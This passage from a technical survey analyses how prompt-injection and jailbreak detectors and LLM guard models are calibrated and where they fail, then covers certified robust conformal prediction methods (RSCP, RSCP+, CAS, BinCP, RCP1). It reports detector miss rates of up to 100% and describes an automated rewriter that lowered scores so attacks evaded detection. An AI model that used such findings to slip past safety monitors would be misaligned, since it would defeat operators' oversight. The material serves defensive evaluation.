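where α is the share of benign texts the operator is willing to block. With 1,000 benign texts and α = 1%, t is roughly the tenth highest score. This is close to split conformal prediction for the label "benign" alone. If later benign texts are exchangeable with C, about 1% of them will set off a false alarm. But no attack enters the calculation, so the share of attacks missed can be anything from 0 to 100%.

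A threshold t fixed on ordinary text keeps its false-alarm rate only on texts of the same kind and length. A detector may scan a long document in short windows and flag it if any window reaches t. If N independent windows each have a false-alarm rate f, the document's rate is 1 − (1 − f)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, where a 1% rate per window becomes 98% for the document. Neighbouring windows are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. To get 1% for the whole document by this formula, f would have to be 0.0025%, or one window in 40,000.

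### Three detectors, four kinds of attack

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, fixed the thresholds of three public detectors and then tested the detectors on other kinds of attacks. The detectors were Protect AI's ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Each threshold gave a 1% false-alarm rate on 399 benign prompts, so it depended on about four high-scoring prompts. Biswas also asked a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge whether a text contained an injection.

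The attacks were 263 direct injections from the same collection as the benign prompts, 396 jailbreaks, and 210 documents with an instruction added. The instruction inserted a scam or misinformation in 60 of the documents, and in the other 150 it hijacked the model's output in a way that was harmless in itself, such as translating it. Each cell below gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of benign texts blocked.

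| Detector | Direct injections | Documents, harmful content | Documents, hijack | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 (t = 0.028) | 54.8% / 1.0% | 65.0% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 39.7% | 13.6% / 1.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M (t = 0.004) | 53.2% / 1.0% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 1.0% / 16.6% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M (t = 0.021) | 83.7% / 1.0% | 90.0% / 2.7% | 96.7% / 2.7% | 8.3% / 19.6% |
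| Language-model judge | 31.2% / 1.0% | 46.7% / 0.1% | 80.5% / 0.1% | 8.1% / 8.8% |

All three classifiers missed more than half of the direct injections, even before the kind of text changed. Groq, which hosts the 22M detector, lists a detection rate of 88.7% at 1% false alarms on its *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* page, while Biswas measured 16.3% at the same false-alarm rate. Groq lists its figure next to a result for English jailbreaks, so the two tests probably used different attacks. On documents with harmful content, the smaller model missed four times as many attacks as the larger one, although Meta's *Prompt Guard* page describes its attack-prevention rate as only slightly lower.

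The low miss rates on jailbreaks need qualification. Both Prompt-Guard-2 models blocked between a sixth and a fifth of the benign prompts in that test, far above the 1% budget. ProtectAI-v2 stayed close to the budget, but it may have been trained on these prompts, since its download page lists the same jailbreak collection among its datasets. Protect AI also warns in its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* that the model does not detect jailbreaks.

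ProtectAI-v2 blocked 39.7% of harmless documents but only 30.7% of those with a hijacking instruction. If one document in 100 carried such an instruction, the selective risk would be 1.15%, compared with 1% if the operator removed the detector and accepted everything.

### How a pooled calibration error hides rare attacks

The usual test of whether a score behaves like a probability is the expected calibration error. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and compares the mean confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right:

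ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured it for nine guard models on 12 datasets. The best averages were 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. Several guards gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%, and Liu and colleagues concluded that guards tend to be overconfident.

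In their most quoted case, however, most of the calibration error appears to come from underconfidence. On jailbreak prompts, the guard WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9%, despite an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real). If that F1 is for the harmful class, as is usual, the error rate was at most 13.4%. Overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the error rate, because confidence can't exceed 100%. So at least 21 of the 35 percentage points came from WildGuard being right more often than its confidence implied.

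Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error over seven benchmarks of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 12.7% for its successor Llama Guard 4, and between 13.8% and 16.6% for three sizes of Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 4's log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, was over three times that of Llama Guard 3.

These averages pool attacks with benign text. Biswas also computed the error on attacks alone, which is the mean of 1 − p because every attack has the true label 1. For the 86M Prompt-Guard-2 on documents with harmful content, the pooled error was 0.062 and the attack-only error was 0.907. The 60 attacks made up 7.2% of the 838 texts, and 7.2% of 0.907 is 0.065. Attacks can therefore account for almost all of the pooled error, which is low because most of the documents are benign.

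Biswas proves that the dilution has no limit. Suppose a detector misses m attacks among N texts by giving each a p close to zero. These attacks fall into the lowest bins, along with the benign texts that the detector rightly scores low. If m_b of them fall into bin b, which holds n_b texts, they raise the share of attacks in that bin by at most m_b/n_b. The bin has weight n_b/N, so its contribution to the pooled error rises by at most m_b/N, and the total over all bins rises by at most m/N. Missing all 60 attacks in a million texts would therefore add at most 0.00006 to the pooled error.

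The proof is sound, but the example is a poor illustration of the danger. Biswas writes that the detector looked well calibrated on the pooled error "exactly where it was most dangerous", but it missed only 13 of those 60 attacks, the best result of the three classifiers on either kind of document. An attack with p = 0.05 adds 0.95 to the sum behind the attack-only error, even though the system blocks it at t = 0.004. The attack-only error also ignores false alarms, so a detector that gave every text p = 1 would have an error of zero. The attack-only error is good evidence that these scores aren't probabilities, but it is a poor guide to how many attacks get through.

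### How much of "severity" comes from the threshold

Biswas's main measure is severity, S, the mean of 1 − p over the missed attacks. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with at least ten misses, while the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. Biswas concludes that when these detectors miss an attack, they do so with almost complete confidence.

Most of that figure follows from the threshold. A missed attack has p < t by definition, so the average of 1 − p over missed attacks is more than 1 − t. If their values of p were spread evenly between 0 and t, S would be 1 − t/2.

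| Detector | t | Lower bound on S | S with an even spread | Reported S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.993–0.999 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998–0.999 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.021 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.990–0.996 |

Biswas acknowledges the lower bound and replies that the missed attacks scored below the threshold by a factor of two to thirty on average. This is a fair reply for ProtectAI-v2, but for the 86M Prompt-Guard-2 on documents, the reported 0.998 is exactly what an even spread of scores would give.

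A more basic problem is that S depends on the scale of the scores. If an operator replaced every p with p^(1/10) and t with t^(1/10), the system would block exactly the same texts as before. But the score of an attack at 0.001 would rise to 0.50, and its 1 − p would fall from 0.999 to 0.50.

The scale can be arbitrary. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one detector five times, changing only the random seed. The threshold with the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the five versions performed almost equally well. The lower bound on S would be 0.99 for one version and about 0.10 for another. For Protect AI's detector, the best threshold on Shire and Kim's data was 0.002.

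Biswas also uses severity to argue against deferral, because a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person would let these attacks through when they don't look uncertain. But whether deferral would catch them depends on how the missed attacks rank among benign texts, which S doesn't measure. An operator could send every text with p between 0.001 and 0.004 to a person. Even though these values are close to zero, this would be worth doing if the band held many attacks and few benign texts.

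### A bad ranking or a misplaced threshold

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above benign texts, with 0.5 being chance. On the hijack documents it was 0.42 for ProtectAI-v2, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the two Prompt-Guard-2 models. Biswas then reset each threshold to allow 1% false alarms on the benign documents. ProtectAI-v2 needed a threshold of 1.000 and missed 99.3% of the hijacks. The 86M Prompt-Guard-2 model missed 96.0%, and the 22M model missed all of them. The miss rates of 69% in the earlier table were that low only because the detectors were blocking so many harmless documents.

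The judge had an AUROC of 0.909 on the same documents but missed 80.5% of the attacks. Its threshold allowed a false-alarm rate of 1% on short prompts but only 0.1% on documents, so it was too strict for documents. Biswas calls this a pure calibration failure, which a better-placed threshold would fix.

A better threshold would probably help the judge, but its AUROC of 0.909 doesn't show by how much. It means that, on average, 9.1% of benign documents rank above an attack. If exactly 9.1% ranked above every attack, a threshold that flags 1% of benign documents would catch no attacks. If 92% of attacks ranked just above the 99th percentile of benign documents and the rest ranked below every benign document, the AUROC would be about the same, but that threshold would catch 92% of attacks. Biswas reports reset thresholds only for the three classifiers, so the judge's detection rate could be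 anywhere in between.

Both problems can occur together. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a score computed from a language model's internal attention. The score had an AUROC of 0.85 on one collection of jailbreaks, but a threshold set on other benign text caught 3% of the attacks. The best threshold for the new text would have caught 25%.

### Curated prompts and real users' prompts

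A threshold set on one sample of benign text can produce too many false alarms on another. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a chat model's internal activity, and a simple check for improbable wording, on four chat models. They set each threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions, then applied it to prompts from real users. For a detector called MTK, the false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could explain a rate of up to about 9%. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded 5%.

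With the curated threshold, MTK blocked nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought its false-alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it then missed many more attacks. On Llama-2, its average detection rate over 12 families of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

Their results also show that a high AUROC is weak evidence of how well a detector works at a given threshold. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of attacks. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of the same family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because most of the attacks' scores were in a narrow range just below the first threshold. With the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, though mean AUROC was as high as 0.962.

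MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with a stored bank of 1,600 examples, so an operator might try to close such a gap by adding examples of the missed family. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the stored examples with ones from that family. On Llama-3, detection of the family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, another chat model, detection of the target family fell, and average detection of the other eleven fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

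### Whether the missed attacks work

A missed attack does harm only if it works on the language model behind the guard. Biswas ran the 210 document injections on two small language models with no other defence, and 41% worked on one and 43% on the other. Of the injections that worked, ProtectAI-v2 and the 86M Prompt-Guard-2 had missed between 53% and 68%, and the 22M model had missed at least 97%. The attacks missed by the two larger detectors worked about as often as the ones they caught.

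Luo and colleagues found a less favourable pattern for jailbreaks. They ran 100 disguised harmful requests on a Llama model, and 27 succeeded. A filter with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% (4 of 27) of the successful ones. It therefore missed 65% of all the attacks and 85% of the successful ones. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for the difference in blocking rates between failed and successful attacks runs from 9 to 45 percentage points.

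None of these attackers had adapted to the detector. Biswas then used an automated rewriter to lower the scores of 91 injections. The share missed rose from 59.3% to 98.9% for the 86M Prompt-Guard-2 and from 64.8% to 86.8% for ProtectAI-v2. But many of the rewritten instructions no longer worked, and only 15.4% and 16.5%, respectively, both got past the detector and succeeded. In the full set of 210 original injections, run on the same language model, 23% and 29% had done both. The rewriter chose texts by their score alone, so its versions probably did less harm than the originals, even though they evaded the detectors more often. An attacker who also checked whether each rewrite still worked could keep the original whenever it did better.

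### Confidence stated in words

A system that can't read a model's probabilities may ask the model to state its confidence, for example "80%". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked such statements, mainly in Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, and reduced average confidence by up to 30%. One attack lowered the stated confidence on 42.5% of questions, by 17.6 points on average where it succeeded, and changed 42% of the answers that had been right. Lower confidence would mostly make a system with a threshold defer when it didn't need to. An attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted has to raise confidence. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, did this for models that answer questions about images, by changing the images slightly while keeping the answers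 identical. A threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images then accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. The threshold applied to a score computed from the model's internal states, and the paper's main results leave out confidence stated in words.

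## The first certified prediction sets and the repair of their guarantee

In the image attacks described so far, nothing limited how far a tiny change to the input could move the score. In 2022 Gendler and colleagues introduced randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), which limits this movement by applying randomized smoothing to the score. It then raises the threshold by the most an attacker could have moved the smoothed score.

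### How far conformal coverage fell

Gendler and colleagues began by measuring the damage to ordinary split conformal prediction with a coverage target of 90%. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the attacker could move each image by a distance of at most ε, in the same norm as the first section's norm ball. They set ε to 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 0.25 for ImageNet. A distance of 0.125 spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image changes each value by about half a brightness step.

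The nonconformity score was one minus the probability of the label, and the attacker used projected gradient descent with full knowledge of the network. Conformal coverage fell to 27.3% on CIFAR-10, 29.2% on CIFAR-100 and 38.0% on ImageNet. The network's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 26.7%, so the prediction set contained the true label only slightly more often than the network's top guess was correct.

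### A score that can't move far

RSCP starts from any nonconformity score s(x, y) between 0 and 1. It adds random noise v to the image, drawing a separate value for each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and averages the score over the noise. Then it applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function Φ of the standard normal distribution:

m(x, y) = E(s(x + v, y))

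S(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(m(x, y))

For example, an average of 0.5 becomes 0, and an average of 0.9 becomes 1.28. The method relies on a lemma that S is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, which means that an attacker who moves x by a distance ε changes S by at most ε/σ. Gendler and colleagues take the lemma from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman and colleagues, 2019). *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) contains an independent proof that uses half-spaces.

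Suppose the average at the clean image x is m, and the attacker moves the image to x̃, a distance ε away. Among all possible scores between 0 and 1 that average m around x, which has the highest average around x̃? Take a point that lies a distance t from x, measured in the direction of the attack. The move multiplies the probability density of the noise at that point by

exp(εt/σ² − ε²/(2σ²)),

which grows with t. The worst possible score therefore puts all its weight as far along the attack direction as it can. It equals 1 at every point beyond some cut-off and 0 everywhere else. For its average around x to be m, the cut-off must be at t = −σΦ⁻¹(m). After the move, t has mean ε instead of 0, and the share of noisy copies beyond the cut-off is Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + ε/σ). No other score can do worse, so

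m(x̃, y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(m(x, y)) + ε/σ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives S(x̃, y) ≤ S(x, y) + ε/σ. The argument assumes only that the network's score lies between 0 and 1, so it works for networks of any size. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) uses the same lemma to certify a network's internal features instead of its labels.

The Φ⁻¹ step matters because an average score near 0 or 1 can move much less than one near the middle, which can move by up to about 0.4 · ε/σ. Suppose ε/σ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.9. Adding the largest possible movement, 0.2, would raise the threshold to 1.1, and every label would stay in the set because no score exceeds 1.1. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, the threshold rises from 1.28 to 1.78, which corresponds to an average score of 0.963.

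### Carrying coverage over to the attacked input

Let q be the threshold from ordinary conformal calibration on the scores S, and let y be the true label. Coverage passes from the clean input to the attacked one in three steps:

1. The clean input x is exchangeable with the calibration data, so S(x, y) ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Whenever that holds, the lemma gives S(x̃, y) ≤ q + ε/σ.
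3. RSCP returns every label whose score is at most q + ε/σ, so the set for x̃ contains y.

The system never needs the clean input. The argument also does not assume that the attacked score has a random rank, the assumption that failed for ordinary conformal prediction.

Suppose the assistant from the first section could smooth its score in this way. (This is only an illustration, since nobody can add Gaussian noise directly to words.) RSCP would raise the assistant's threshold on the averaged κ from 0.90 to 0.963. The stricter threshold helps here because smoothing limits how much an attacker can raise a hostile request's score. The earlier calculation had no such limit, so a stricter threshold didn't help.

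The second step works for any known limit M on how far a score can move. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a paper on control systems, uses it to account for the change in score caused by a new control policy, with no attacker involved. RSCP itself covers a narrower set of threats. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* points out that RSCP does not protect the calibration data and measures changes to the test input only by the distance above.

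An operator can also leave the threshold at q and estimate how far an attack could reduce coverage. An attacker can push a true label past q only if its score was already above q − ε/σ. The share of calibration scores at or below that level is therefore an approximate lower bound on conformal coverage under attack.

### What the noise costs

The guarantee holds for any σ. More noise makes ε/σ smaller, but it also makes the images harder to classify. Gendler and colleagues chose σ = 2ε, which gives the ratio of 0.5 in the example. For a CIFAR image, the noise then moves the input more than 100 times as far as the attacker is allowed to move it. An ordinary network, not trained on such noise, classifies these images poorly. In one test on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, RSCP with such a network returned nine of the ten labels on average.

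They therefore trained their networks on noisy images, which reduced accuracy on clean ones. At σ = 0.25, clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to 75.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.0% to 50.7% on CIFAR-100. At σ = 0.5, it fell from 75.7% to 61.0% on ImageNet.

Conformal coverage under an attack designed for smoothed classifiers was already 86.8%, 87.1% and 88.1% on the three datasets with these networks and the smoothed score, but without the raised threshold. Nearly all of the recovery from about 30% therefore came from the noise. The raised threshold added the last few points of coverage and made the guarantee provable. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) repeated the experiment with RSCP and reported coverage of 93.5%, 93.4% and 94.1%, with sets of 2.1, 14.3 and 16.6 labels on average. Coverage exceeds the target because the attack doesn't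 reach the worst case that the lemma allows for.

The sets are larger even when nobody attacks. Gendler and colleagues suggest running a detector first and raising the threshold only for inputs it flags. This would keep most sets small, but the ordinary threshold would apply to any attack the detector missed, so the certificate would be only as reliable as the detector.

### The missing error term

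Nobody can compute the average m exactly for a neural network, so RSCP estimates it from N noisy copies of the image, with N = 256 for the CIFAR datasets and 64 for ImageNet. Yan and colleagues, two of whom had helped invent RSCP, pointed out that the proof applies to the exact average while the algorithm uses the estimate. The estimates for x and x̃ each have their own error, so they can differ by more than ε/σ even when the exact values don't.

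Near the ends of the scale, even a small error in the estimate can exceed what the raised threshold allows for. If the exact average is 0.990 and the estimate is 0.999, Φ⁻¹ turns the difference of 0.009 into 0.76, while the threshold allows for only 0.5. Gendler and colleagues had named a bound on this error as future work, and in their tests, using more noisy copies barely changed coverage. No experiment had shown coverage below the target, but the flaw in the proof matters because a certificate also has to hold for attacks that nobody has tried.

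Bounding the error of each estimate separately fails on the calibration set, because the threshold depends on all of the set's scores, so all the bounds must hold at once. If the errors are independent and each of 10,000 estimates is within its bound with probability 99.9%, the chance that all of them are is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

### RSCP+ and the Hoeffding term

Yan and colleagues avoid the problem by using the estimate itself, the average m̂(x, y) over N noisy copies, as the score. This score is random, but the system draws fresh noise in the same way for every example, so calibration and test scores remain exchangeable. The threshold therefore needs no correction for error in the calibration scores. Two errors remain for the test example, one for the clean input and one for the attacked input.

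Hoeffding's inequality bounds each of them. The average of N independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most e^(−2Nt²), and the same holds for falling short. Setting this probability equal to β and solving for t gives

b = √(−ln β / (2N)).

The new method, RSCP+, calibrates at the slightly stricter level 1 − α + 2β to pay for two possible failures. For the true label y, the chain is now:

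1. m̂(x, y) ≤ q, with probability at least 1 − α + 2β, by conformal prediction.
2. m(x, y) ≤ m̂(x, y) + b, except with probability β.
3. m(x̃, y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(m(x, y)) + ε/σ), always, by the lemma.
4. m̂(x̃, y) ≤ m(x̃, y) + b, except with probability β.

The probabilities of failure add up to at most α. So with probability at least 1 − α,

m̂(x̃, y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + ε/σ) + b,

and RSCP+ returns every label that satisfies this inequality. The last step of the chain assumes that the attacker chooses x̃ before the system draws its noise. An attacker who knew the noise in advance, for example because the system always used the same random seed, could search for an input on which the estimate was far off.

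The values are again q = 0.9, ε/σ = 0.5 and β = 0.001. With N = 256, b is 0.116, so q + b is 1.016. An average score can't be above 1, so every label stays in the set. With N = 10,000, b is 0.019, so q + b is 0.919. Φ⁻¹(0.919) is 1.40, adding 0.5 gives 1.90, Φ(1.90) is 0.971, and adding b again gives 0.990.

| Noisy copies N | b | Highest estimated score that stays in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.116 | every label stays |
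| 1,000 | 0.059 | every label stays |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.990 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.971 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.963 |

At these settings, RSCP+ needs about 5,200 noisy copies before it can exclude any label. Yan and colleagues used 256 in their main tests, and RSCP+ on its own returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

### Two ways to shrink the sets

Raising a threshold by M lets in an extra share of true labels of about M times the density of their scores near the threshold, and wrong labels come in with them. Post-training transformation (PTT) therefore thins out the scores around the threshold. It changes each score in two steps:

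1. Replace the score with its rank r, from 0 to 1, among the true-label scores of 500 held-out examples.
2. Replace r with 1 / (1 + e^(−400(r − 0.9))), a steep S-shaped curve centred on the 90th percentile.

The transformation turns a score at the 89th percentile into 0.02, one at the 90th into 0.5, and one at the 91st into 0.98. It preserves the order of the scores, so ordinary conformal prediction would return the same sets as before. It makes a difference in RSCP+ because RSCP+ averages the transformed scores over the noise. That average is roughly the share of noisy copies on which the label scores above the 90th percentile. The lemma still applies because it covers any score between 0 and 1.

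PTT also moves the threshold away from 1, where b does the most harm. If the threshold on the transformed scores is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the inequality with N = 256 gives 0.903, and RSCP+ can exclude labels that score above that value.

The mechanism works much as intended. In a test with the original RSCP on CIFAR-10, the raised threshold added 0.63 labels per set before the transformation and 0.31 after it, while the rest of the set stayed at about 1.5 labels. But PTT does not guarantee smaller sets. Yan and colleagues built an artificial case where it made them slightly larger, and Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) object in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* that the benefit often depends on how well the held-out examples represent the calibration set.

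Robust conformal training (RCT) instead changes the network, retraining its last layer while simulating RSCP on every batch of training images. It computes a threshold from one part of the batch, raises it by ε/σ, and uses it to form prediction sets for the other part. The training penalizes sets that are large or miss the true label. RCT replaces the sorting and the cut-off with smooth approximations so that they are differentiable, and it estimates the average over noise from eight noisy copies of each image.

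The simulated noise and raised threshold are essential to RCT. An earlier form of conformal training without them increased the average size of RSCP's prediction sets on CIFAR-10 from 2.1 labels to 3.5, while RCT reduced it to 1.9. Retraining with RCT took about 95 minutes on two graphics cards, compared with 50 for the earlier method.

On ImageNet, PTT with the simple score still returned all 1,000 labels. Yan and colleagues then replaced Hoeffding's inequality in step 4 with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives a tighter bound when scores vary little across the noisy copies. For a label that scores 1 on every copy, b falls from 0.116 to 0.070. They couldn't do the same in step 2 because the system never receives the clean input and can't measure how much that input's scores vary.

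| Average set size, N = 256 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ alone | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| with PTT | 2.29 | 26.06 | 1,000 |
| with PTT and RCT | 2.29 | 18.30 | not tested |
| with PTT and the Bernstein bound | – | – | 59.12 |

The best sets are smaller than those of RSCP+ alone by factors of 4.36, 5.46 and 16.9. On ImageNet, the average set size had a standard deviation of 136 over 50 random splits of the data into calibration and test images. This is consistent with a complete failure in one split, where every set held all 1,000 labels, and an average of about 40 labels in the other 49. An operator calibrates only once and could get the bad split.

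### What a set of all labels is worth

When every set contains all the labels, the certificate is true but the acceptance rate is zero. As Jeary and colleagues note, such sets support no useful inference, and the operator could have the same guarantee without a classifier.

The factors of 4.36, 5.46 and 16.9 are therefore measured against a method that gives no information, and the first is 10 divided by 2.29. A comparison with the original RSCP, which has no error term, better shows how much larger the prediction sets have to be for the proof to hold. In the table below, all the methods use PTT, and the ImageNet figures for RSCP+ use the Bernstein bound.

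| Average set size | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+, N = 256 | 2.29 | 26.06 | 59.12 |
| RSCP+, N = 512 | 2.09 | 13.60 | 19.68 |
| RSCP+, N = 1,024 | 1.95 | 12.43 | 10.34 |
| RSCP, no error term, on attacked images | 1.78 | 10.78 | 8.52 |

With 1,024 noisy copies, the repaired guarantee makes the sets only about 10% to 20% larger, so the main drawback is computing time. Gendler and colleagues needed 0.44 seconds per ImageNet image for 64 copies, compared with 0.10 seconds for a single ordinary run. At that rate, 1,024 copies would take about seven seconds per image on the same hardware.

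An operator can't tell from a small average set size how often the system could act alone, which requires a set with a single label. If every CIFAR-10 set has at least one label and the average is 2.29, the share of single-label sets could be anywhere from zero, if every set has two or three labels, to 86%, if the rest have all ten.

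## Smaller certified sets with fewer model runs

RSCP+ has a sound proof, but its sets are small only if the network runs on about 1,000 noisy copies of each image. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for security research, and the University of Cologne have since developed three methods that return smaller sets or need fewer runs. CAS (2024) takes more runs than RSCP+ but makes better use of them, so its sets are smaller. BinCP (2025) can work with about 150 runs, and RCP1 (2025) needs one.

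| Method | What the proof bounds | Where the allowance for the attacker enters | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ | the average noisy score | every label of the test image | 256 to 1,024 |
| CAS | the same average, from the whole distribution of noisy scores | every calibration score, or every label of the test image | 10,000 |
| BinCP | the share of noisy copies that reach a cut-off | one number, after calibration | 150 to 2,000 |
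| RCP1 | the probability that the set contains the true label | the level used in calibration | 1 |

All three use a conformity score s(x, y), which is high when label y fits image x. A label enters the set when its score is at or above the threshold, and the attacker tries to lower the true label's score.

### CAS and the distribution of noisy scores

The lemma behind RSCP uses only the average m of the noisy scores, so its bound has to cover the worst case with that average, in which every noisy copy scores either 0 or 1. Real scores are usually less extreme, and CAS exploits this.

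Suppose the true label scores 0.8 on half of the noisy copies and 0.4 on the other half, for an average of 0.6, and r/σ is 0.5. If we know only the average, the lowest value an attacker could reach is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.5) = 0.40. But the share of copies that score 0.8 can't fall from 50% to less than Φ(0 − 0.5) = 31%, and the rest still score 0.4, so the average can't fall below 0.52.

In general, CAS cuts the range of scores at points 0 = b₁ < b₂ < … < b_m = 1 and measures the share u_j of noisy copies that score above b_j. The attacked average is then at least

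Σ (from j = 2 to m − 1) (b_j − b_(j−1)) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(u_j) − r/σ).

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, which introduced CAS, applies such bounds to either the test scores or the calibration scores. The first option follows RSCP and raises the score of every label of the test image by as much as the attacker could have lowered it. The second replaces every calibration score with its lower bound, computes the threshold from those bounds and leaves the test scores unchanged. This is valid because the lower bounds for the calibration images and for the clean test image are exchangeable, and the attacked test score can't be below the clean test image's lower bound. The second option needs one bound per calibration image instead of one per label per test image. For 204 calibration images and 100 test images from CIFAR-10, this reduced the computing time, excluding the network itself, from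 3.1 seconds to 0.9.

The weakness of CAS is sampling error. It must estimate a whole distribution for each calibration image, and all the estimates must be good enough at once. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that CAS's sets grew quickly with fewer than 2,000 runs per image. On ImageNet, with 2,000 runs and a 90% coverage target, CAS returned all 1,000 labels. The original CAS paper reports smaller ImageNet sets, but without correcting for sampling error, the same omission that Yan and colleagues found in RSCP.

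### BinCP and a single yes-or-no certificate

BinCP turns each noisy score into a yes or a no, depending on whether it reaches a cut-off τ. Calibration finds the cut-off:

1. Fix a share p. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski used 60% for images.
2. For each calibration image, find the score that the true label reaches on a share p of the noisy copies. This is a quantile of the noisy scores, where RSCP and CAS use the mean.
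3. Treat these quantiles as ordinary conformity scores and take their conformal threshold as τ.
4. For a new image, return every label that scores at least τ on a share p of the noisy copies.

This gives the usual guarantee for clean images. Against an attacker, BinCP keeps τ and lowers only the required share, from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

With p = 60% and σ = 0.5, a label needs the support of 40% of the noisy copies at radius 0.25, and 23% at radius 0.5. The operator computes this percentage once for each radius and uses it for all images, because the worst case depends only on p and r/σ. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski prove that the resulting sets are identical to those from bounding every calibration image or every test label separately.

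Yes-or-no answers also reduce the sampling error, because exact binomial limits apply to them. If a wrong label reaches τ on none of 150 noisy copies, then with about 99.99% confidence it would reach τ on fewer than 6% of all possible noisy copies. Hoeffding's inequality, which RSCP+ uses, gives a limit of 17.5% at the same confidence.

Even so, BinCP fails when the radius is large compared with the noise. At r = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the required share is 0.3%. A label that reaches τ on none of 2,000 copies could still have a true share as high as 0.46% at that level of certainty, so BinCP can't exclude it. In the tests at these settings, every set contained all ten CIFAR-10 labels.

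The table below gives the average number of labels per set on CIFAR-10, with a 90% target and σ = 0.5. All methods ran on networks trained with noise and used 100 to 250 calibration images.

| Radius | CAS, 2,000 runs | BinCP, 2,000 runs | BinCP, 150 runs | RCP1, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.95 | 2.56 | 3.4 | 2.94 |
| 0.25 | 3.27 | 2.84 | 3.8 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 4.22 | 3.52 | 4.6 | 5.30 |
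| 0.75 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 5.9 | 10 |

With equal numbers of runs, BinCP returns smaller sets than CAS at every radius. The difference is larger with less noise. At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, CAS sets averaged 7.8 labels and BinCP sets averaged 3.5. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski present 150 runs as enough for CIFAR-10, but at σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, reducing the runs to 150 adds about one label per BinCP set, which makes the sets larger than those of CAS with 2,000 runs.

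### RCP1 certifies the coverage probability

RCP1 is ordinary split conformal prediction, except that it adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the test image, and it calibrates at a stricter level. It doesn't estimate an average, so it has no sampling error to correct for.

The score of a single noisy copy can jump by any amount when the image changes, so RCP1 doesn't bound it. Instead, Zargarbashi and colleagues bound the probability, over the noise, that the prediction set contains the true label. Let 1 − α′ be the level used in calibration and q the resulting threshold. The proof has five steps:

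1. Every image gets noise from the same distribution, so the noisy examples are exchangeable. For a clean test image, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α′, averaged over both the data and the noise.
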